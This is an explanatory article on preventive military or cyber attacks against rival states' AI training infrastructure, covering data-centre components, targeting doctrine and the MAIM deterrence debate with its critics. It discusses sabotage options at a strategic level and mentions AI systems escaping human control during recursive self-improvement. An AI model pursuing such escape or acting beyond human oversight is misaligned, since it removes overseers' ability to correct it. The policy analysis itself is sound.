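# Military Attack on Rival AI Training Infrastructure: Targeting, Damage Assessment and Verification of Destruction

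## What an AI training capability consists of and what destroying it would mean

A military attack on AI training infrastructure is one state's use of force or sabotage against the data centres, chips and other means that a rival uses to build AI. The idea entered strategic debate because some strategists expect AI to shift the balance of power between states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to a state's bid for AI dominance with sabotage, ranging from degrading a training run to physically damaging the site. Such an attack would be preventive, because the attacker wants to stop a capability that does not exist yet, not an imminent strike.

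Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and damaged another in Bahrain. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, expects the Yandex strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race, since Russia may lag the United States and China by three to five years. These attacks provide some evidence about what happens to a data centre in a war, but much less about what would happen to a leading AI programme, because a data centre is only one of the things a programme needs.

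### How developers train a large model

A language model is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called weights, that start out random. The developer feeds in text cut into short pieces, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training program compares these probabilities with the piece that came next, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and moves the weight slightly that way. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and η is a small step size. The program repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. Later stages use worked examples and rewards to adjust the same weights further, turning the text predictor into a usable assistant.

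Training requires a vast amount of conceptually simple arithmetic. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took around 500 trillion trillion operations, which would take a 2024 iPad about 400,000 years. Developers therefore spread the work over thousands of accelerators, chips built for this arithmetic (mostly GPUs), and network them into a training cluster. Each accelerator handles a share of the text or of the model, and they exchange results constantly, so a single failed chip can hold up the rest.

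*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of training on 504 GPUs, describes runs that keep hundreds of chips synchronized for weeks and treats interruptions and restarts as normal. Developers therefore save regular checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model from which the run can resume.

### The parts, and how hard each is to replace

| Part | Physical? | Can the owner copy it? | Time to replace |
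|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Yes | No | Depends on access to suppliers; open-ended for a state that exporters shut out |
| Buildings, power and cooling | Yes | No | Mostly one to 3.6 years |
| Training data | No, files | Yes | Hours or days from a backup; far longer to collect again |
| Weights and checkpoints | No, files | Yes | Hours or days from a backup; otherwise a new training run |
| Software and methods | No, files and know-how | Mostly | Short for the code, longer for the know-how |
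| Skilled staff | People | No, though they teach and move | Months to hire, years to train |
| Chip supply | Factories, machines and know-how | No | Several years for an advanced plant |

Only the building times are based on measurements. The other entries are rough orders of magnitude, and a particular country could fall well outside them. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a range in Epoch AI's data of just over a year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. One outlier is a cluster that xAI reportedly built in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years. Computing equipment is by far the largest expense in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI, so a state that rebuilds the shell but has no chips to put in it has replaced little of what it lost.

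Russia is in roughly that position. Its Yandex machines ran on Nvidia's A100, an American-designed accelerator, and Martin judges that Russia will not easily replace them. He also notes that engineers have left since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a loss that new construction cannot reverse. A country that imports its chips depends on factories abroad, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe Taiwan as central to AI chip production. An attack on the importer's data centres leaves those factories intact, and whether it can still get chips from them depends on trade policy and smuggling.

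Weights, by contrast, are easy to store and carry. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion of them. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of the files as 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per weight. They would fit on a consumer portable drive. Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* reports about 500 gigabytes for a model that xAI trained and used in 2024, and eight GPUs are enough to run it. Checkpoints are larger, because resuming a run also requires the values that the training program tracks for each weight. A checkpoint for a model of K3's size would still take only some tens of terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard drives.

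The hardware side of the comparison has to rely on other models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was probably trained on a cluster of 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and that Grok 4 used the equivalent of about 100,000 of Nvidia's later H100s. A current Nvidia cabinet is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 accelerators and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. At that density, 100,000 chips fill nearly 1,400 cabinets, not counting cooling equipment. One large American site that Epoch AI uses as its example will cover more land than 450 football pitches and cost $32 billion with its equipment, but the trained model such a site produces can be stored on a device that fits in a coat pocket.

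Files can be copied, but their owners do not always copy them. Six months after the Iranian strikes, Amazon Web Services concluded that it could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the damaged sites. By then, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, most customers were working again from backups or copies in other regions. An AI developer has much stronger reasons than an ordinary cloud customer to keep a second copy of its most valuable files, but also a reason to keep few, since each copy adds to the risk of theft. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore separate "compute security", which is about knowing where chips are, from "information security", which is about stopping weights from leaking. An attacker can count surviving chips more easily than surviving copies of a file.

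A training capability includes software and staff as well as machines, and destroying the building does not remove what its engineers know. *From Detection to Recovery* cites the developers of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters (weights), who trained it on 60 servers of new Nvidia chips. When they went from 16 servers to 60, throughput fell by about 22 per cent until they retuned the system, and a data-loading fault once stretched the start-up to more than eight hours. A team that had already solved such problems would rebuild faster than a newcomer with identical machines.

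### The size of the largest sites

Electrical power is the usual measure of a data center's size, since outsiders can estimate it more easily than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest operating site in November 2026 at about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware alone, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. The next two sites come to about 946 and 824 megawatts, and the largest one under construction should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These estimates are based on satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for the largest site gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 megawatts.

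Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists 96 sites with a total power of 15.1 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a dataset of 86 sites covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute in September, so much of the world's capacity is outside the dataset. Since mid-2024, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months in power and every seven months in computing capacity.

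Sites can rank differently on those two measures. The site with the most power ranks third by compute, with the equivalent of 818,000 H100s, while the site with the most compute has the equivalent of 1,112,000 and draws less electricity. The difference lies in the chips. A Huawei data centre in China, built on the company's own Ascend chips, has an estimated 7 per cent of the leading site's capacity. Estimating how much compute a country has lost therefore requires knowing which chips were in the building as well as how much power it drew.

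### Four outcomes that people run together

"Destroying a rival's AI capability" can mean at least four things, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

The most limited aim of an attack would be to interrupt a training run. Developers routinely interrupt their own runs and design for it. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips with spare machines standing by, fast restarts, and an alarm that goes off if three minutes pass without a completed training step. If the hardware and a recent checkpoint survive, the developer loses the work since that checkpoint and the time it takes to restart. Corrupting the run undetected could waste more work and time, but the developer would still have its machines, data and staff.

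Disabling a site goes further because it stops the hardware there, temporarily or permanently, but it may not stop work on any particular model. Operators use the same facilities for experiments, training and serving customers, and Epoch AI cautions that a data centre is not necessarily devoted to a single training run. The run the attacker wants to stop may be in another building or already finished. If it was at the disabled site, the developer can resume it elsewhere, provided that a checkpoint is stored off-site and another cluster is large enough. In its guide, Epoch AI expected single-site training to remain the norm for about two more years, though with little confidence. As long as it does, losing the only site large enough for the run would set the developer back badly, though losing a smaller one, such as its fourth largest, might hardly matter.

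How much an attack reduces a country's compute depends on the country's total as well as the amount destroyed. Epoch AI projects that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. A one-gigawatt site would then be between 3 and 5 per cent of the national total, so its destruction would be a small loss for the country, though a serious one for the owner. A state with three notable supercomputers is far more exposed. Even after a large loss, the effect on training depends on how the surviving accelerators are used, because a government in a hurry could move them from chatbots and office software to a training run. It might also rent capacity abroad.

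Of the four outcomes, removing the ability to build a given class of model matters most for deterrence, and it is the only one that requires the attacker to specify which model. A run that needs *C* operations takes *T* = *C* / (*u* × *R*) seconds, where *R* is the cluster's peak speed in operations per second and *u* is the fraction of that peak achieved in practice. Epoch AI estimates *R* for its example site at 2 × 10²¹ when complete. If *u* is 0.4 and the rival is willing to wait six months, training another model with Grok 4's compute, 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would take about 4 per cent of that site. But the compute used to train leading models has been growing about fivefold a year, so a model two years further along that trend would need 25 times as much compute and practically all of the site.

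Suppose an attack wrecks nine-tenths of the site and the remaining tenth still works as one cluster. Its owner could train another Grok 4 in under three months, but the larger model would take about five years. The attack has therefore removed the capability to train the larger model while barely affecting the capability to train another Grok 4. An attacker who had only promised to "stop the rival's AI" could call this a success or a failure. The threshold also changes over time, because better methods lower *C* and new chips raise *R* again, so the delay an attack causes needs its own calculation. Destroying hardware also does not remove a model that the rival has already trained and copied.

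### Why the objective has to come first

Armed forces use a standard procedure to link what they attack to what they want to achieve. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides it into six phases, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) uses nearly the same phases. First, the commander sets the objective. Analysts then study the opponent's capability as a system, on the principle that a target's importance depends mainly on its relationship to other targets. Staff compare the available means, lethal or otherwise, and the commander decides which to use and assigns forces. The forces plan in detail and act. Finally, assessors judge whether the action had the intended effect, and their findings inform the next round.

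Assessment comes last in this cycle, but planners set its standard at the start, when they define the objective. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call for measures and indicators alongside the objective, and NATO requires outcomes that are "observable, measurable, and achievable". "Set back the rival's AI programme" fails that test because it specifies no quantity, level or date, so no later observation could show that the attack had failed. "Leave the rival unable to train a model above 10²⁸ operations within a year" would pass, at least on paper. Analysts would know to look for surviving accelerators, checkpoints and incoming chips, and to compare them with a baseline inventory, the best account of what existed before the attack. They might not be able to find all of this out, but they would know what information was missing.

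The Yandex strikes show that people judge the same attack differently when they have not agreed on a standard for success. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian attacks on its data centres, so the disruption to Russian email, payments and navigation already counted as a result. Martin, who was interested in AI, looked instead at the A100s and Russia's chances of replacing them. President Zelenskyy suggested that the strikes had reduced bot activity on social media, but others soon disputed this.

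## The case for threatening to disable a rival's AI project

Ukraine was already at war with Russia when the drones hit Yandex, so it needed no theory about AI to justify the strikes. A March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang deals with a harder case, in which two nuclear powers are at peace and one concludes that the other's AI project is too dangerous to leave alone. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was chief executive of Scale AI when the paper came out.

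The paper was partly a reply to a 2024 proposal that the United States run a new Manhattan Project, reach superintelligence first and then tell other countries what to do. In an interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that the American lead had become too small to rely on and that satellites would spot such a project anyway. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" from the air, as David Abecassis notes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. Hendrycks and colleagues instead expect states to threaten sabotage without any such agreement.

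### Why a rival's success would look intolerable

Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including weapons research. If only one state had it, that state might build missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike, or find the submarines and mobile launchers that its rivals expect to survive a first strike. The rivals' nuclear weapons would then no longer protect them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that the speed at which that state could invent and field new weapons would matter more than any single weapon.

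Even a small lead in AI could be reason for fear because of "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out entirely by themselves. Hendrycks gives the example of a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly has 100,000 artificial ones, each working 100 times as fast as a person. In 2025 China was only about six months behind the United States, according to Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and could probably steal what it had not yet built. But even a far smaller speed-up than in Hendrycks's example would make a six-month lead matter much more. If research ran ten times faster, the leader could make five years' worth of progress, at the old pace, before its rival started its own recursion.

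That progress might not defeat nuclear weapons. Commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, treats nuclear deterrence as the central question, arguing that the winner of the race will not "rule the world" if deterrence survives. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable every warhead, and thinks that dozens might remain. A frightened government would not need proof that it was about to lose its deterrent before acting, but it would need enough confidence to justify risking a war, and nobody knows how much that is.

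Hendrycks and Khoja think assurances would not calm such a government, and say that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. *Demonstrating Restraint*, a 2026 paper on this problem, is less pessimistic. It grants that a credible promise would be hard to make if rivals were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. But if they were only worried about this, which the paper treats as the more realistic case, assurances might keep them from starting a preventive conflict. Delaney mentions one possible safeguard, a rule in the AI's specification against helping to overthrow foreign governments, but he suspects that Washington would be reluctant to accept such a limit.

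A developer's promise of good behaviour doesn't help if it loses control of its own system. In a recursion, AI systems would design their successors with very little human oversight, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even the developer's allies would have reason to be alarmed. This fear doesn't depend on the developer gaining a lasting lead or a way around nuclear weapons. But a state that threatens to sabotage a rival's recursion as a danger to everyone could hardly run one itself.

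### Why the threat might work

The case also depends on AI projects being easier to disable than to defend. A leading project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings that are hard to hide, and its chips come from a fragile supply chain. Most laboratories have weak security by the standards of a foreign intelligence service. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that securing them against a superpower would take many years and mean losing much of their workforce.

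A state could try to defend its AI project by putting the machines underground. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the size and heat of the buildings make this difficult, and that protecting a project against sabotage would take a lot of time and effort that it needs to stay competitive. Rivals could also threaten an underground site while it was still under construction. The argument holds even if burial is possible, as long as it is slow enough that a state attempting it would lose the race. Wildeford and Delaney object that developers might instead spread training over many sites, which would also weaken the argument.

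Rivals would have both a motive and the means to disable each other's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and military cyber commands already prepare to disrupt it, so a government could acquire the means before its leaders accept any theory about superintelligence. Once each side expects the other to sabotage any attempt at dominance, neither gains much by trying. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that mutual deterrence has the benefit of slowing both sides, whereas a state in a race tries to slow its opponent while speeding up itself.

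It is not always clear whether Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a forecast or a recommendation. An early version of the paper, which Hendrycks posted online as *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, said that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". The April 2025 revision says they "may threaten to sabotage" them, and the authors deny that they are advocating attacks. Yet their TIME op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, predicted that MAIM would become the default regime and also urged the United States to make its threat clear. The director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the paper "a call to action". A recommendation has to be shown to be better than the alternatives, whereas a forecast depends on how governments behave, and Hendrycks admitted in an interview that he was not describing what China currently thought.

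Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated the probability of each step in the forecast, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He gives a probability of about 70 per cent that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives about 60 per cent that it carries out attacks that delay American development by at least six months, and if it does, about 60 per cent that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. These are one person's judgements, and the multiplication is rough because, as he notes, China's willingness to attack depends partly on how it expects Washington to respond. Because the argument requires all three steps, even giving each one 80 per cent would produce an overall probability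 of only about 51 per cent.

### The ladder from espionage to war

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange a state's options as an escalation ladder, an idea from nuclear strategy. The actions become increasingly severe, with a chance to stop and negotiate after each one.

| Step | Purpose | What a rival could infer from it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learn how far the project has got and whether it is a threat | Little, unless it catches the spies |
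| Covert sabotage | Slow the project without a public confrontation | Possibly nothing, since it may blame an ordinary fault |
| Overt cyberattack | Disrupt the project openly | Someone objects to this project and may go further |
| Strike on a data centre | Physically disable the hardware | The attacker will risk a war to stop the project |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten things the rival values apart from AI | The conflict is no longer only about AI |

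The order and purposes of the steps come from the paper, while the last column is inferred from how visible each action is. Covert sabotage fits poorly on a ladder whose steps are meant to send a message. Developers report that large training runs often break down, so a well-hidden attack may delay the rival without it learning that anyone objects. An open attack sends a clearer message but makes it harder for the victim's government to let the matter drop.

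Hendrycks and colleagues want states to rely on the lower steps and think that strikes are probably unnecessary; in the interview Hendrycks called them "pretty needless". This approach depends on the lower steps remaining effective. *Against racing to AGI*, which is sympathetic to MAIM, warns that AI may make leading projects much more resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable. Better security at the laboratories could therefore leave a worried rival with a choice between bombing and doing nothing.

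### What would keep it stable

A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues ask states to communicate red lines, the points at which a project would provoke sabotage. The main one they propose is fully autonomous recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI without human involvement. They also want each side to understand the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a general war. Groups that care little about such signals could use smuggled chips to run dangerous projects, which is one reason the paper pairs deterrence with export enforcement.

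The rivals must also be able to see each other's projects. The paper's model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory. Inspections of data centres could serve a similar purpose by helping states tell an autonomous research project from a chatbot service, which would make them less likely to attack the wrong one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another MIRI publication, sets a similar condition for what it calls a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, in which each side needs enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them.

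Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect model weights from terrorists and rogue states, but their deterrence strategy works best if a superpower's spies can still get in. Delaney therefore suggests that a government which prefers MAIM should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. Developers and their insurers are unlikely to welcome that advice. Agreed inspections would avoid the problem, since they could reveal what a cluster is doing without exposing the weights, but they require some trust between rivals, and the threats were necessary because that trust was missing.

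The last physical condition is distance from cities. Nuclear planners came to prefer targeting military bases over populations, and Hendrycks and colleagues apply this principle, "city avoidance", to data centres. If new sites were built in remote places, an attack would endanger fewer people nearby and might provoke a milder response. Remoteness would not protect civilians who depend on the site's computing, since they could be anywhere.

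### The defence of September 2025

Critics objected to nearly every step of the argument. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered several of them in an essay, which Khoja thought might make a better case for AI deterrence than the original paper.

Much of the criticism concerned red lines. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, because a developer can add computing power in steps too small to seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that recursion is a specific activity that states can name and watch for, and that vague threats can also deter. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying the threshold, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This example offers only limited support, because everybody notices a blackout,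 unlike a gradual increase in automation, and Hendrycks himself had told Frazier that economic interdependence also discourages such attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja do accept that a line drawn at "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would mean too little to guide anyone.

Abecassis also worries that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections run from months to years, and that if a recursion could be faster, states could agree on an earlier red line to allow more time. If Abecassis is right, ordinary preparations for a recursion would have to trigger the threatened action, and these are much harder to tell apart from legitimate research.

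Proponents dismiss the objection that a victim may not know who sabotaged its project. They argue that a government that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start it, whoever would be responsible. That is true of deterrence in general but hard to reconcile with the escalation ladder, because the victim of an anonymous attack does not know whose red line it has crossed or whom to negotiate with.

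*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises the hardest objection, which is that a state loses roughly as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it has little reason not to try. Suppose that success is worth *V*, that sabotage stops the project with probability *p*, and that the attempt costs *c* whatever happens. Trying is worthwhile whenever (1 − *p*) × *V* is greater than *c*. If dominance is worth 100 times the cost of the attempt, even a 95 per cent chance of sabotage leaves an expected benefit of five times that cost. To deter such a state, its rivals would have to stop almost every attempt or threaten something besides the project.

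Hendrycks and Khoja concede that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. It could push the rival to use less risky methods and spend money on protection, and it could expose the rival's intentions if the rival refused every request for transparency. They still doubt that a state would continue its project whatever the consequences, but steering and slowing a project is a more modest aim than stopping it.

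They also concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead states to attack too early or by mistake. They think these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and that MAIM's rules would reduce them. This holds if governments would turn to sabotage anyway, but if most would not have considered it, a doctrine that leads them to prepare for it adds to the danger. Wildeford and Delaney lean towards the second possibility, since governments now treat AI training as normal business and a missile attack on a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

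### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each nuclear power can absorb a first strike and still devastate the attacker, so neither strikes. Hendrycks told Frazier that he chose the acronym MAIM largely as an allusion to MAD. He and Khoja agree that the structures of MAIM and MAD "differ significantly". These differences affect what a threat to disable a rival's AI project can be expected to achieve.

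MAD puts whole societies at risk, while MAIM, at least on the lower steps of its ladder, risks only an AI project, which a state can survive losing. Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that outweighs the gain from an act, from deterrence by denial, which makes the act unlikely to succeed. The RAND objection is strong because MAIM works mainly by denial, and a threat to spoil an attempt has to be very reliable if the prize is large.

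The timing also differs from nuclear deterrence, in which a state carries out its threat after it is attacked. A state that waited for its rival to complete a superintelligence might have nothing left to retaliate with. Hendrycks and colleagues described the sabotage as preventive in their abstract but retaliatory in their conclusion. The later essay calls it "preemption" and compares it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Strategists usually reserve that word for a strike against an enemy who is about to attack. It fits here only if a rival's sole access to superintelligence is itself an imminent threat, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe; otherwise the attack is preventive.

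*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the contrast in a formula. In a nuclear standoff, let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the opponent, *D* the damage if it fails, and *I* the cost of the attempt. Striking becomes worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π.

If *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, a prize of about 12 is enough to tempt an attacker with a nine-in-ten chance of disarming its opponent. If the chance is one in ten, the prize has to exceed 910. Protected retaliatory forces keep this chance, π, low, so both sides can safely wait. The paper finds no such protection in a race to artificial general intelligence, because the loser cannot strike back at a winner that dominates every domain, and suffers along with everyone else if the winner loses control. MAIM is meant to supply the missing penalty earlier, while the laggard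 can still act.

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with MAD on seven features that they think make MAD work. They conclude that MAIM lacks a clear red line, clear visibility, clear attribution and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether a state could still retaliate after being attacked, whether its attack would succeed, and whether the technology would stay under control. Hendrycks and Khoja reject the comparison, arguing that MAIM does not depend on retaliation and that MAD has survived with its assumptions under strain. They are right that the ability to retaliate matters less when the threat is preventive, but visibility and the chance of success matter just as much. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article agreed that these two features make it less stable than MAD.

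Success is also harder to observe than in nuclear deterrence. Early-warning systems can detect a missile launch, and the damage from a retaliatory nuclear strike would be obvious. After an attack on a data centre, the project may continue elsewhere from a copied checkpoint, and the attacker may not find out. A rival's failure to build superintelligence is also weak evidence that deterrence worked, because the rival may simply not know how to build it. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the difficulty of observing thresholds among the first limits of the nuclear analogy, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes the same criticism of MAIM specifically.

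Some analysts draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War. MAD became stable partly because submarines and hardened silos protected the weapons, whereas under MAIM states would leave their AI projects exposed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Deterrence could also protect data centres instead of threatening them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues in which rival powers coexist because each would retaliate for an attack on its essential AI infrastructure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States declare a deterrent posture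 of this kind, with responses including economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, and calls its absence a significant gap in American strategy.

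## The case against relying on attack

The RAND analysts prefer resilience because they think threatening AI projects would make war more likely. Rehman and colleagues published their objections in March 2025, the same month as the MAIM paper, and Wildeford and Delaney built on them in their essay. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, want to stop the development of superintelligence altogether and doubt that sabotage between rivals would achieve this.

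### How a limited attack could turn into a war

A strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on the homeland of a nuclear power. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. The attacker would be gambling that the resulting conflict would stay small. A cyberattack might not be much safer. Wildeford and Delaney write that, under the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

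Proponents of MAIM reply that states would stay on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, and that sabotaging a bid for total power is self-defence. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja think those words better describe the bid for dominance. Whether a war follows, however, depends on how the victim sees the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja also credit vague American threats of nuclear retaliation with protecting the power grid from cyberattack, which weakens their own case. If those threats work, they should also discourage cyberattacks on the largest data centres, provided that Washington values them as highly as the grid.

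After an attack, the victim's government would face pressure to retaliate. Hawks would call a settlement weakness, and the public might see it as giving in to blackmail. Data centres also support the wider economy and the armed forces, so the attack might look more hostile than the attacker intended. The victim might also have promised to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative American strategy of committing to massive retaliation, protecting AI projects and keeping their progress secret. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without well-understood red lines. A president who had made such a promise would have to start a larger war or break the promise.

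There are also reasons to expect restraint. Delaney argues that American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for American ones. David Abecassis of MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the players representing the two countries commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both sides kept developing AI at a reduced pace. This is some evidence that covert sabotage need not escalate, but he has yet to see a game in which any form of attack halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and players in a game don't have to answer to voters.

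Because sabotage is weak, relying on it risks escalation. Abecassis points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If sabotage can only delay a project, the attacker has to threaten other things as well. That turns deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, which strategists generally consider more likely to escalate. An attacker could not easily do more damage with conventional weapons either. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker trying to stop a single training run would not need to hit hundreds, so his objection applies mainly to attempts to cripple a whole national programme.

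Retaliation could also follow from a misunderstanding. A cyberattack on a data centre might be the whole operation or the start of a general war, and the victim might have little time to find out which. The victim might also blame the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another state's coding style and methods, and Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. The United States could then punish China for a Russian operation. The reader who defended MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay replied that physical strikes, at least, are attributable.

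The agreed escalation ladder is supposed to prevent such mistakes. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if it fails, the early acts of sabotage would show that the rival had crossed a line. The rival would then have to read an attack as a limited warning just when it had most reason to fear something worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open how states could keep their attacks narrow and make clear that they were aiming at data centres, not cities.

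Once both sides expect an attack, waiting becomes dangerous. The RAND commentary, which Mazarr quotes, predicts that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The reason for haste differs from that in a nuclear crisis, because an attack on a data centre leaves the victim's missiles and hackers untouched. Here, a side that waits may lose its chance to attack. The rival might finish moving its machines underground, or it might build superintelligence first and, as Mazarr argues, use it to block any later attack.

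Threatening an underground site during construction, as MAIM's defenders suggest, would mean deciding about war earlier, when the building might contain no AI. Hendrycks and Khoja would also see hostile intent in a rival's decision to protect its project and refuse transparency, whereas Frelinger and Mueller recommend resilience as a way to deter conflict. A government that made its project resilient only to survive an attack could therefore look aggressive to a government that followed MAIM.

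Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for this pressure. They warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Agreed red lines and inspections would then give frightened governments something to try before war. This is a good answer if governments are as frightened as the two expect.

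### Whether governments believe the premise

Mazarr, whose essay was online by February 2026, thought that neither side was behaving as though it faced defeat, and that American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. He says most reports of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and in which China's open models could win it influence abroad. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Both describe Chinese opinion from outside, and that opinion could change quickly if AI progress became more alarming.

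If this account is right, it weakens the forecast that China will attack. It may also help explain why, export controls aside, the two countries were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, a question Abecassis raised in April 2025. But Chinese scepticism also hurts the prospects for a treaty, because Beijing would have little reason to accept burdensome limits on a technology it does not expect anyone to build.

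Mazarr thinks the gradual view is also correct. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", earlier in some fields than in others. Biology and strategic decision-making, for example, may be too complex for greater intelligence to produce quick results, and even a brilliant discovery needs testing and a factory. No single advance would then give one country complete dominance, so none would justify a preventive war. He instead expects a series of smaller dangers, such as a terrorist's pathogen, cyberattacks on infrastructure or an AI system that escapes human control. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little about most of them. He concedes that leaders who wrongly expected a sudden leap might still attack.

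The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames Washington for much of the danger in the AI race. It argues that American policymakers and think tanks have come to treat the competition as zero-sum because they believe whoever reaches something like artificial general intelligence first will win. It says this framing increases the risk of conflict between the United States and China, possibly over Taiwan. MAIM rests on a similar theory about the value of winning, so a government that adopted it could strengthen the belief that makes the race dangerous.

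Delaney suggests that attacks on AI sites in the United States would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Such an attack may therefore be most likely during a war that began for other reasons, as was the case when Ukraine struck Yandex. The escalation argument would then carry less weight, because much of the escalation would already have happened, though an attack on the homeland could still make the war far worse.

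### Weighing the risk of war against a faster race

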